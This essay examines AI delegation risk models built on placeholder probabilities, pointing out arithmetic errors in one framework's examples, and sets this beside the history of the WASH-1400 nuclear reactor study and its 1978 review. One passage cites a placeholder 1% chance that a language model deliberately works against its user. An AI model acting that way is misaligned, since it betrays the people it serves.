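# Do AI risk models built on placeholder numbers inform decisions or mislead them?

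## What is a quantified risk model, and what is a placeholder in it?

A quantified risk model is a calculation that combines probabilities, and often damages, into an overall estimate of risk. Nuclear engineers built the first large ones in the 1970s. Researchers now build them for AI, partly because companies increasingly delegate to AI systems, giving them the authority to do tasks such as answering customers or deploying new code. Companies want to know how much harm to expect before they delegate. An engineer can often look up how frequently a given type of pump has failed, but there are few comparable records for AI systems, so AI risk models use many probabilities that nobody has measured.

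Risk in this engineering sense has two ingredients. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take their definition from an international safety standard, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. To turn that into arithmetic, an analyst lists the harm modes, meaning the specific ways in which a delegated task can cause damage. The analyst then multiplies each one's probability (p) by its damage (d) and adds up the products:

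risk = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + … + pₙ × dₙ

Ozzie Gooen illustrates the sum in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Core Concepts* with an employee who can write checks. A clerical error has a probability of 0.01 and costs $1,000, an unauthorized payment 0.001 and $50,000, and fraud 0.0001 and $500,000. Multiplying each probability by its cost gives $10, $50 and $50, so the risk is $110. This is an average over many periods. In about 99 periods out of 100 nothing goes wrong, and very occasionally the employer loses half a million dollars.

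The length of a "period" matters because a 1% chance of error per check is a far larger risk than a 1% chance per year. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) address this by splitting the probability into how often somebody starts a harmful sequence of events and the probability that the sequence then runs to its end. They multiply these two numbers by the harm a completed sequence would cause.

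### How the probabilities combine

A harm usually requires several things to go wrong, so modellers calculate its probability from the probabilities of those events. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method nuclear engineers use, does this with two kinds of diagram. One is the fault tree, which traces an accident back to its causes. The causes meet at "gates", and each gate represents a rule for combining their probabilities. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual on the technique.

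At an AND gate, everything below has to fail:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

Suppose a human reviewer misses one bad code change in 10, and an automatic test misses one in 20. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the other, both safeguards miss a bad change with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. But if the same subtle bugs are hard for both to catch, so that the test misses half of what the reviewer missed, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, ten times as large. In the extreme, one event disables several safeguards at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

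At an OR gate, one failure is enough:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction keeps the model from double-counting cases where both events happen. It makes little difference when the probabilities are small, so analysts often just add them. For two independent failures with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001, the result is 0.02098 with the subtraction and 0.021 without it.

An event tree runs the other way, from a first failure to its possible outcomes. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that begins when a company releases a model able to write convincing phishing messages. The tree branches on whether somebody adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attack, and, if they do not, whether it reaches critical infrastructure. The analyst gives each branch a probability, given the branches before it. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each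 path, adds up the paths that lead to the same outcome, and multiplies the total by how often the first event occurs.

The shortest version is a chain. Murray and colleagues quote one, from a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which the probability of a harmful scenario is

P(capability exists) × P(misused, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

With invented values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the chain multiplies to 0.001. The words "given that" mean that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the calculation doesn't need to assume the steps are independent. A modeller introduces that assumption by using the probability of harm in general as the third value, which ignores that somebody capable of the misuse may also be better than average at causing harm.

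The sum over harm modes is more reliable here, because average harms can be added whether or not the events are related, as long as no damage is counted twice.

### From a single figure to a range

So far every input has been a point estimate, a single number. Propagation means carrying the uncertainty in the inputs through the calculation to the result, and modellers usually do it by Monte Carlo simulation. They replace each number with a probability distribution, a range of values weighted by how likely they are. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, runs the calculation and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times, and the recorded results form a distribution.

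The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Calculator* includes an example with three monthly risks: a 5% chance of a data-processing error that costs $500, a 1% chance of a security vulnerability that costs $5,000, and an 8% chance of a wrong recommendation that costs $1,000. Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding the results gives $155. Over 10,000 simulated rounds, the average is $222, the median is $166, and 90% of the results fall between $58 and $557. The simulated average is higher than $155 because the three damages are medians, and the calculator assumes a skewed distribution in which a few very large losses pull the average well above the median. Using the average damages in the original sum also gives $222, so the difference does not come from sampling.

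So propagation corrects a total that was too low and shows how wide the uncertainty is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission insists on showing this uncertainty, stating in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the results of a PRA "can't be reduced to a single number". Paté-Cornell (2025), a specialist in engineering risk, likewise describes a risk by the chances that losses will exceed various levels.

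The calculator multiplies each damage by its probability before adding, so the range shows how the expected monthly loss varies from round to round, not how actual losses vary from month to month. Gooen misreads the 95th percentile, $557, as the kind of bad month that comes once in 20. If the three harm modes are independent, there is an 87% chance that none of them happens in a given month, so the median monthly loss is zero.

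Nor does simulation improve the inputs. Somebody chose the spread around the 5%, just as somebody chose the 5%.

### Measured, elicited and placeholder parameters

The inputs of a model are its parameters, and they come from very different places.

A measured parameter is an estimate from observed trials or incidents. If a coding agent breaks something in 50 of 1,000 test tasks, the measured rate is 5%. Its sampling error is easy to calculate (about 0.7 percentage points either way), but the figure holds only for tasks like those in the test. Evidence of this kind is starting to appear for delegated work. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes controlled tests of how well information survives when people delegate document work to a language model.

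An elicited parameter is an estimate obtained through a set procedure from experts, or from a language model used in their place. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts each gave a best guess for every input, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. A single model of ransomware attacks required 50 such estimates from each expert. Murray and colleagues also explore using language models as estimators, after checking their answers against those of human experts.

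A careful procedure separates expert elicitation from guessing. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Expert Elicitation Guide*, Gooen recommends asking how many of 1,000 customer queries over the next 12 months will get a factually wrong answer that the customer then acts on, rather than asking "What's the probability this AI will fail?" Several experts should answer separately, with ranges, and someone should record the question's exact wording and the experts' reasons.

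A placeholder parameter is a number that a modeller puts in so that the model can run, without data or careful expert judgement to support it. Some placeholders are defaults for teams without logs, test results or expert estimates. The Delegation Risk Framework's *FAQ & Common Objections* suggests a failure probability of 0.1 for anything a language model writes and 0.01 for ordinary code. Other placeholders are verbal descriptions turned into numbers. On the scale in the framework's *Delegation Risk Calculator*, 0.001 stands for "rare but plausible" and 0.0001 for very rare events that need an adversary.

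A 0.05 from a thousand trials and a 0.05 that somebody typed to fill a cell have the same effect on a model's result. The result doesn't show where either number came from, so readers can only tell them apart if the modelers label them.

### A model made of placeholders

Gooen's Delegation Risk Framework is a useful case because Gooen is unusually frank about its limits. Gooen wrote about 100,000 words of it in a few days with "substantial assistance" from Claude, Anthropic's language model. In *About This Site*, Gooen calls the specific formulas and numbers "illustrative, not validated", warns that some of the figures may be hallucinations (plausible details that a language model has made up), and says that nobody has tested the recommendations in working systems. Gooen's stated reason for publishing anyway is to get criticism while the ideas can still change. In the *Introduction*, Gooen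 also concedes that the result is "only as good as your estimates".

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Estimates Registry* sorts numbers into High, Medium, Low and Speculative confidence, and defines Speculative as "Placeholder for discussion; not yet suitable for decisions." This rule is sensible, but the framework's site applies it unevenly. *Probability Priors* puts the chance that a general language model deliberately works against its user at 1%, with the note "Placeholder pending research", but grades that number Low instead of Speculative. The same page puts the failure rate of ordinary, well-tested code at 0.01% with High confidence, while the risk calculator's suggested rate for ordinary code is about 1%, a hundred times as high.

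The main worked example in the Delegation Risk Framework is a research assistant with three parts. A summarizer condenses papers, a code deployer puts software into service, and a coordinator assigns tasks and grants permissions. Each part has two harm modes.

| Component | Harm mode | Probability | Damage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | Misrepresents a paper's findings | 0.02 | $5,000 | $100 |
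| Summarizer | Leaks proprietary data | 0.001 | $50,000 | $50 |
| Code deployer | Deploys buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Code deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Coordinator | Sends a task to the wrong place | 0.01 | $2,000 | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.005 | $100,000 | $500 |

The expected harm is therefore $150 a month from the summarizer, $1,100 from the code deployer and $520 from the coordinator, for a total of $1,770. Gooen supposes that the organization will accept $2,000 of expected harm a month. The assistant is $230 under that budget, and the code deployer alone uses 55% of it.

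None of the six probabilities has a source, a confidence grade or a time period, even though the budget is monthly. If the 5% chance of buggy code applies to each deployment and the team deploys 20 times a month, that one line comes to $20,000 a month, ten times the whole budget.

The budget isn't a firm number either, because how much expected harm to accept is a choice rather than an estimate. The site's advice on it is also inconsistent. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quick Start* suggests budgets that rise with the stakes, from $500–2,000 a month for internal tools to $10,000–50,000 a month for high-stakes autonomous systems. The framework's *Quick Reference* suggests budgets that fall as the stakes rise, from $50,000–100,000 a year for an internal tool to $100–1,000 a year for a safety-critical one.

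### The missing $1,000

Because the code deployer contributes most to the total, Gooen then adds a verifier, a program that checks code before it goes live and catches 99% of malicious deployments. The probability of harm from malicious code falls from 0.0001 to 0.0001 × 0.01, and the product of that probability and the damage falls from $100 to $1. Gooen gives the new total as $671.

The items add up to $1,671. The summarizer still costs $150 and the coordinator $520, and the code deployer now costs $1,001, because the verifier doesn't reduce the $1,000 for buggy code. The $671 total leaves out that $1,000. If the verifier also caught 99% of bugs, $10 of that amount would remain and the total would be $681. The total would be $671 only if the verifier caught every bug.

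The verifier saves $99 a month, but the published total implies a saving of $1,099. If the verifier costs $500 a month to run, a team using the published figure would expect to gain about $600 a month by building it, but would actually lose about $400.

This error is easy to miss because the wrong total differs from the right one only by a missing leading digit. The table for the verifier shows only the malicious-code line, so anyone checking the sum has to rebuild it from the earlier tables. Readers also expect a large drop by then, since the verifier was introduced as the remedy for the code deployer's risk. If a shop's accounts listed its monthly takings as $671 instead of $1,671, the owner would notice, knowing roughly what the shop takes. But nobody has a similar sense of what the expected harm of a research assistant should be, and both totals are equally plausible because neither is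 based on observed losses.

Because of this error, Gooen's annualized total is about $8,000 when it should be about $20,000. Gooen calls the $8,000 roughly comparable to the target for a nuclear plant, which is $10,000 a year (a one-in-a-million annual chance of core damage, times $10 billion), but the correct figure is twice that target.

Other sums on the site are also wrong. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *A Walk-Through*, about a courier carrying $1,000 in cash, the items after the second safeguard add up to $15.50, but the stated total is $16.50. After the third, the stated total is $5.25, which is less than the $10 expected cost of late delivery that no safeguard has reduced.

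A correct sum can also mislead if it leaves out possible failures. The Delegation Risk Framework's *5-Minute Introduction* estimates the risk from a chatbot that answers employees' questions at $56 a month, against a budget of $500, and concludes: "Within budget. Ship it." The quick-start guide puts the risk from what appears to be the same chatbot at $156, because Gooen also included a leak of sensitive information there.

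The decision to "ship it" rests on figures that their author calls illustrative. A decision-maker could read the research assistant's $1,770 as an absolute estimate of how large the risk is and compare it with the budget. They could take only a relative estimate from the model, that the code deployer is worse than the summarizer and needs attention first. Or they could ignore the numbers and keep the list of six things that might go wrong. Which of these uses is justified when nobody has measured any of the numbers behind the total?

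## What did reviewers find wrong with the first nuclear risk study?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, led about 60 people on it for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. In 1978, a group of reviewers praised the study's method but couldn't tell whether its main result, an estimate of total risk, was too high or too low. The commission had to work out what it could use that estimate for.

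### Why the government wanted a probability

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In 1957 one of its laboratories calculated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts how opponents of nuclear power seized on these figures. The AEC replied that such an accident was extremely unlikely, but it had only a poll of experts to support this claim.

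Earlier attempts to calculate the probability of a major reactor accident had gone badly. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) describes one by General Electric in the 1950s, when the company ran the government's plutonium reactors. After eight months, it found that it couldn't get realistic figures, partly because its statisticians didn't know reactors and its engineers didn't know statistics. The AEC obtained two more estimates in the 1960s. A contractor with little operating data put the upper limit at one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The other estimate, based on a mixture of judgement and failure data, ranged from one in 100 million years to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff decided the figures were useless, and the AEC didn't publish them.

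By 1972 the AEC could no longer avoid the question of accident risk, because a senator wanted a new accident study and a court had ordered the agency to consider a wider range of hazards. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser who met Rasmussen that March to plan the work, was worried and asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" James Ramey, one of the commissioners, was more interested in publicity and added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones.

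Rasmussen won the AEC commissioners' final approval to fund the study in May 1973 by telling them that a core melt with serious health effects had a probability of about one in a million. That estimate was not far from a placeholder. According to Wellock, it was "more judgment than method", since Rasmussen had not yet done much fault-tree work.

### Estimating something that had never happened

In a core melt, the fuel overheats until it liquefies, and it may then release large amounts of radioactivity. No commercial reactor had ever had one. By 1978 the largest US reactors had run for about 300 years in total, which is too short a record to establish a small probability. If each reactor had a 1% chance of melting every year, there would be about a 5% chance of no melts in 300 reactor-years. The record therefore suggested that the yearly chance of a melt was below 1% per reactor, but not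 how far below.

Rasmussen's team instead calculated the probability of a meltdown from the probabilities of individual failures. They drew event trees to trace what could follow a first failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and used fault trees to estimate how likely each safety system was to fail. They took failure rates from reactor records where possible, then from other industries, and relied on engineers' judgement where there were no records. Then they added up the probabilities of the sequences that ended in a meltdown. They analysed two reactors in detail and extended the results to 100.

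The study's 1974 draft put the probability of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, about 60 times the one in a million that regulators had long assumed. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common causes, not from the large accidents that reactor designers had concentrated on. These findings count against the suspicion that the AEC just got the answer it wanted. Henry Kendall, a physicist and a founder of the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that the agency badly needed a report that called reactors completely safe, and "that's what they got." His remark is unfair as a description of the model, though it fits the summary better.

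### What the public heard

The full study was nearly a foot thick, so most readers read the short Executive Summary instead. In it, the NRC stated that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. One chart showed the risk from 100 nuclear plants as close to the risk from meteors. A table put a person's yearly chance of dying at one in 4,000 for motor accidents, one in 2 million for lightning, and one in 5 billion for reactor accidents.

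The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, repeated these comparisons in its press release. In the release, quoted in the notes to a statement that a later chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the chairman at the time called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion from January 1979, the presenter Jim Lehrer said the study's main finding was that a serious nuclear accident was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, or once in a million years. Viewers were not told that, at one in 17,000 per reactor a year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a core melt about once every 170 years. The two figures are compatible because the team expected most melts to kill few people or none in the short term.

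The table of risks also mixed measured numbers with modeled ones without marking which were which. The chances of dying in a car or by lightning came from counting deaths, while the one in 5 billion figure came from a model.

The charts also left out most of the deaths that people fear from radiation, because they counted only people who would die soon after an accident and not those who would die of cancer years later. The team explained in a footnote that comparable long-term figures didn't exist for other kinds of accident, but labeled the axis only "Fatalities". Several commenters on the draft asked for "early fatalities" instead, but the team didn't make the change.

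Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw nuclear policy, objected that supporters were using the study to help pass a law limiting what companies would have to pay after an accident. In March 1977 he asked the NRC to have a new summary written. The NRC refused but agreed to an independent review.

### Why the error bounds were too narrow

The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the seven-member review group, which included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no side. In September 1978, the group reported that it couldn't determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated" (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

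The reviewers could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them against each other. The study gave operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency and used cautious regulatory assumptions for many uncertain inputs, which might have made its probabilities too high. But it also handled common-cause failures badly and might have missed whole types of accident, so the probabilities could be too low. Because all of these problems made the estimates less certain, the reviewers could still be sure that the study had understated its margins of error.

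Rasmussen's team had given their probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in each direction, so the draft's estimate of one in 17,000 had a range from one in 85,000 to one in 3,400. The reviewers were confident that 5 was too small but didn't offer a replacement, saying they hadn't had time to work one out.

Part of the problem was too little data. The team sometimes derived an entire probability distribution from a few data points. They also used failure rates from ordinary industry. The reviewers thought this was the best anyone could do, but a valve that works well in a chemical plant may not work in the heat, steam and radiation of a reactor accident. The team also didn't carry all the uncertainties through to the end of the calculation.

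The study extended its results from two reactors to 100, which made its estimates less reliable because reactors differ. One of the two had an automatic pump shutoff that many others lacked, and this reduced the calculated probability of one kind of core melt by a factor of 10.

The damage estimates had similar problems. The team assumed evacuation would be ineffective a third of the time. Lewis and colleagues thought the "ineffective" case might be the average one. If so, about three times as many people would die soon after an accident. For cancers at low dose rates, they thought most experts' estimates would be less than five times the study's figures, and certainly less than ten times.

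Some of the flaws mattered little. The team nearly always used a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that becomes a symmetrical bell when plotted in powers of ten, even when the data looked nothing like one. The reviewers judged that this would make an estimate wrong by a factor of two, or three at most. The team also used a "smoothing" procedure that moved probability between accident categories for no good reason. The reviewers called this "plain wrong", although it had little effect and happened to raise the estimated risk. They added that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

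### Three control rods

The reviewers' most famous objection is to the Rasmussen team's calculation of the probability that three neighbouring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to go in during an emergency shutdown, or scram. Operators insert these rods to absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. The calculation is short enough to do by hand.

They had a measured probability for one rod, 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 attempts. They had no such figure for three rods failing together, so they calculated a lower and an upper bound. If the rods fail independently, the probability is

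10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

For the upper bound they assumed that all three rods fail in 1% of the cases in which one does:

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

One bound is a million times the other. The team took the geometric mean, which means multiplying the two numbers and taking the square root:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average is very different:

(10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

| Method | Probability that all three rods fail | Roughly one in |
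|---|---|---|
| Rods fail independently | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion |
| All fail in 1% of single failures | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| Geometric mean, used in the study | 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion |
| Ordinary average | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 million |

The choice of average changes the answer by a factor of 500, and nothing known about control rods favours one average over the other. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

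The reviewers first objected to the lower bound, which they called absurd. Rods in the same reactor share a design and a shutdown system, so one defect can disable many of them. This had already happened in Germany, where all the new relays in one reactor's scram circuit were defective because their plastic coating hadn't cured properly.

The reviewers also saw no reason to treat the upper bound, 10⁻⁶, and the lower bound, 10⁻¹², as equally plausible. The geometric mean is the midpoint in powers of ten, so using it as the best estimate assumes that the truth is equally likely to lie on either side. But if the lower bound is absurd, the truth is probably much closer to the upper one.

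The geometric mean also lets an analyst shrink the estimate by choosing an even less plausible lower bound. Lowering it from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁶ would cut the estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹¹, making the reactor look 100 times safer although nobody had learned anything about the rods. The ordinary average would hardly change.

Even if one accepts the team's log-normal distribution, 10⁻⁹ is its median, not its average. If the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lower bound and a 5% chance of being above the upper one, the average is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is higher than the upper bound.

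NRC staff later produced an estimate that the reviewers thought far better. They started from the defective German relays, the one such failure in 659 reactor-years of experience, which gives a rate of about 0.0015 a year. With monthly tests, a failed system would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the probability that it is out of order when somebody needs it is

0.0015 × 2/52 ≈ 0.00006

This is four to five times the study's own estimate for the shutdown system. It rests on a single event, which is not much, but a reader can see which event it is and argue about whether it should count. (The reviewers noted that a similar fault had turned up in tests at a plant in Minnesota before it started operating.)

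The reviewers preferred bounds to a point estimate when data were this scarce. The bounds have to be narrow enough to be useful, and the range from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ is too wide. An analyst can test the bounds by seeing how much the result changes under different methods of calculation, and should then carry the whole range through to the final answer. For the rods, that would have meant saying the probability was at most about one in a million, provided the 1% was right. Nobody needs a more exact figure if the reactor is safe enough at that probability, and if it isn't, an estimate of one in a billion is falsely reassuring.

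### What the trees left out

A fault tree contains only the failures that somebody thought of. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no analysis could be complete in a mathematical sense, and asked whether the study team had missed anything big enough to double the total risk. Some were reassured that nobody had found a new accident sequence of that size after three years, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown ways to melt a core and show with high confidence that the total was well below the limit set by experience.

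The reviewers agreed that the study team had been too quick to treat fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error as negligible. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama knocked out several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. At the worst point, the reactor's only source of replacement water was a pump meant for another purpose. Workers repaired the relief valves in time and shut the reactor down safely. The study's final report, published seven months later, still did not present fire as an important cause of reactor accidents.

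The team did analyse the Browns Ferry fire in an appendix, and part of that analysis shows how a formula can produce a number that contains no information. The last four relief valves stopped working after five and a half hours. The team wanted to know how likely they had been to fail sooner, when the reactor was hotter and the danger greater. They assumed that the valves failed at random, with an average life equal to the observed five and a half hours, which gives

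1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

The observed time cancels out of this calculation, so the answer would still be 63% whether the valves had lasted five minutes or five years. The valves ran on compressed air and failed because it ran out, not at random. The reviewers pointed out that the same formula gives a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15% chance of going 500 miles on its next tank.

For earthquakes, the team reasoned that at least two safety systems would have to fail before the core melted. They forgot to allow for the number of possible pairs of systems, and estimated the chance of a double failure with the same square-root method they had used for the rods. But an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once, so independence is a very poor starting assumption. The reviewers weren't convinced that any part of the study dealt fully with common-cause failures, and thought the best protection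 was to prevent the events that start them, such as fires and floods.

### Why outsiders couldn't check it

Other engineers would have found many of these mistakes earlier if they had been able to follow the calculations. Lewis and colleagues called the study "inscrutable". It had no index, and they found it hard to locate the final word on a subject. About 30 pages on common-cause failures appeared twice, word for word, and another part of the study referred readers to both places without saying that the text was the same.

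The reviewers also complained that the team often didn't say which probabilities came from experiments, which from judgement and which from a model. An engineer who doubted a figure therefore couldn't tell whether to ask about the tests behind it or the person who had estimated it.

The team invited comments on the draft and received more than 1,800 pages. But outside reviewers had little time, and many of the country's experts worked for the nuclear industry. The team also sometimes evaded good criticisms. To defend fault trees, it presented 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the real one. It didn't mention that these cases involved simple devices, such as meters and switches, in which one component of known reliability determines the result. Accurate predictions for such devices are weak evidence for a model of a whole reactor.

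Asked about groundwater, the study team said that radioactive strontium from an accident would stay well below the permitted level in a small river. The reviewers redid the calculation with the study's own numbers and found that the strontium would reach ten times the limit. Anyone who could find those numbers could have caught the error with simple arithmetic.

The Union of Concerned Scientists went further and accused the team of dishonesty. An internal memo had set out two ways of handling quality control, one of which was to collect only evidence that it was adequate. The reviewers rejected the accusation because the memo's author had recommended the other approach, but they strongly criticized the team for considering the first at all. Von Hippel dissociated himself from that part of the review.

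The reviewers were most critical of the Executive Summary. They concluded that it didn't really summarize the study, since it understated both the consequences of accidents and the uncertainty of the probabilities. They described its tone as generally "soothing" and thought the NRC should have published its comparisons as a separate document.

### What the reviewers defended

Despite these criticisms, Lewis and colleagues called fault trees and event trees "sound" and recommended that the NRC use them more widely and expand their use faster. The study had already drawn attention to a check valve weakness that was the largest contributor to the melt probability of one of the two reactors, and plants with the same problem had dealt with it.

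The reviewers also defended subjective probabilities against critics who dismissed them as mere opinion. Their example was horse racing, where the final odds are pure opinion yet match the results remarkably well over time. The comparison is a little generous, because bettors see thousands of races finish and nobody had seen a core melt. The reviewers answered that engineers had judged individual steps, many of a kind they knew from experience, rather than guessing the probability of a melt directly. They asked for extra caution where there was no experience at all, as with the failure of a reactor's main pressure vessel, and wanted every judgement labelled as such.

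The industry's reply went further in defending the study. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, a report for the Electric Power Research Institute, Science Applications, Inc. concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, and that if it was too low, it was by a factor of less than 4. The industry had an interest in this conclusion, which implied that the public was safer than Rasmussen had said. But the company also reached a less convenient conclusion, in agreement with the reviewers, that the error bars were too small. It put the factor at 13.

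The two sides disagreed about whether the estimate was biased in a known direction, but agreed that it was much less certain than its authors had claimed. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said that Rasmussen probably agreed too. When asked whether nuclear power was less safe than people had thought, Lewis said no: "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were." Kendall took the same uncertainty to mean that nobody could rule out reactors being unsafe.

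### The regulator withdraws its endorsement

The NRC accepted the findings on January 18, 1979, about ten weeks before the Three Mile Island accident. In the statement that Hendrie sent to Congress, the commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. They supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment and still allowed their staff to use it under new rules, mainly to compare designs and accident sequences. But they no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable.

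## Did nuclear risk models improve safety all the same?

Rasmussen's team did better at ranking accidents than at estimating their total probability. They ranked small pipe breaks, human error and transients among the important risks. A transient is a disturbance to the reactor's normal operation, such as a loss of outside power.

Small breaks are dangerous because they need a different response from large ones. Bartel explains that when a large pipe breaks, the pressure in the reactor falls quickly and automatic low-pressure pumps can flood the core. After a small break the pressure stays high, so operators have to rely on high-pressure pumps that deliver much less water. The Lewis reviewers took this ranking seriously and complained in 1978 that the regulator's priorities still didn't reflect the importance of small breaks, transients and human error.

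### What Three Mile Island confirmed

On March 28, 1979, the pumps in the secondary cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped working. The backup pumps also failed because of an unauthorized maintenance procedure. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed, and cooling water escaped through it for hours. Operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps needed to cool the core, and part of the core melted.

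This was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate, under John Kemeny, pointed out that it was the most probable type of accident in the study's analysis of a similar reactor. A later review committee went further and called the accident, in effect, a confirmation of the study's prediction. (The committee's report is in Taylor (1990), *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, and Rasmussen was one of its nine members.)

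Rasmussen's team had identified the right kind of accident but not its details, so "prediction" is too strong a word. The reactor they had analysed came from another manufacturer and had different steam generators. As Bartel notes, the team had not identified a sequence in which operators turned off the pumps they needed.

The accident gave less support to the study's absolute numbers. If the yearly chance of a core melt was one in 17,000 per reactor, as the study estimated, the chance of seeing one in the first 300 reactor-years was about 2% (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). This suggests the estimate was too low, though a single accident can't prove it. But far less radioactivity escaped than the study's figures implied.

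### The 1979 rules

Ten weeks before the accident, the commissioners had already given their staff different rules for ranking risks and for estimating their absolute size. Under these instructions, which Hendrie sent to Congress, staff could use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate which accident sequences mattered most, provided the sequences were similar enough that poor data wouldn't spoil the comparison. They could use it to estimate the absolute failure probability of a safety system only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or show that their analysis erred on the side of caution.

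The commissioners were stricter about the study's own figures. They told staff not to use the figures as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but let staff use them to compare designs or requirements if staff explicitly addressed the reviewers' criticisms. Anyone who compared the study's totals with other risks had to show how uncertain the totals were and mention how hard it is to be confident in an estimate far lower than experience can establish.

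The commissioners listed uses for the study's methodology, including evaluating new designs, reassessing old rules and setting priorities for inspections. Later accounts made the commissioners' rules sound harsher than they were. The committee in Taylor, for example, recalled that the NRC had told its staff to avoid both the study and its methodology.

A ranking of accident sequences can be more reliable than their total risk, because an error that changes every estimate by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. Suppose an analyst puts the yearly chance of one sequence at 4 in 100,000 and of another at 1 in 100,000, and both require the same kind of pump to fail. If that pump fails three times as often as the analyst assumed, the total should be three times as high, but the first sequence is still four times as likely as the second.

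But if the second sequence depends on an operator's mistake instead, and operators make that mistake ten times as often as the analyst assumed, its probability rises to 10 in 100,000 and it overtakes the first. So a ranking is reliable only when the same errors affect all the sequences in it, which is why the commissioners required similarity.

### How the method came back

After Three Mile Island, Kemeny's commission and a separate NRC inquiry led by Mitchell Rogovin recommended more work on accident probabilities. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006), Rogovin's group noted that the techniques had improved since 1975 but the agency had been slow to adopt them.

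By 1984 the NRC's staff could review a collection of PRAs for individual plants. They put the uncertainty in the core-melt frequency at about a factor of 10 for accidents that start inside the plant, and at a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction for fires, floods and earthquakes. They conceded that nobody could check the totals directly, because accidents expected about once in 10,000 reactor-years are too rare to provide enough data.

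In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every plant to look for weaknesses specific to that plant, and all of them chose to do a PRA. Two years later the agency published NUREG-1150, a new analysis of five plants, including the two that Rasmussen's team had studied. It estimated the yearly chance of a core melt at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per plant. Meanwhile, the agency's advisers were complaining that its staff used PRA inconsistently. *A Review of NRC Staff Uses of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (NRC, 1994) describes the working group that the agency set up in response.

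The regulator formally endorsed PRA in a policy statement in the Federal Register (1995). Before Three Mile Island, it had used probabilistic criteria only in special areas, such as the danger from tornadoes or nearby aircraft. The commissioners now wanted PRA used more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data supported it. Alongside it they kept the older "deterministic" approach, in which a plant's designer has to show that the plant can survive a fixed list of accidents. They also kept the principle of defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails.

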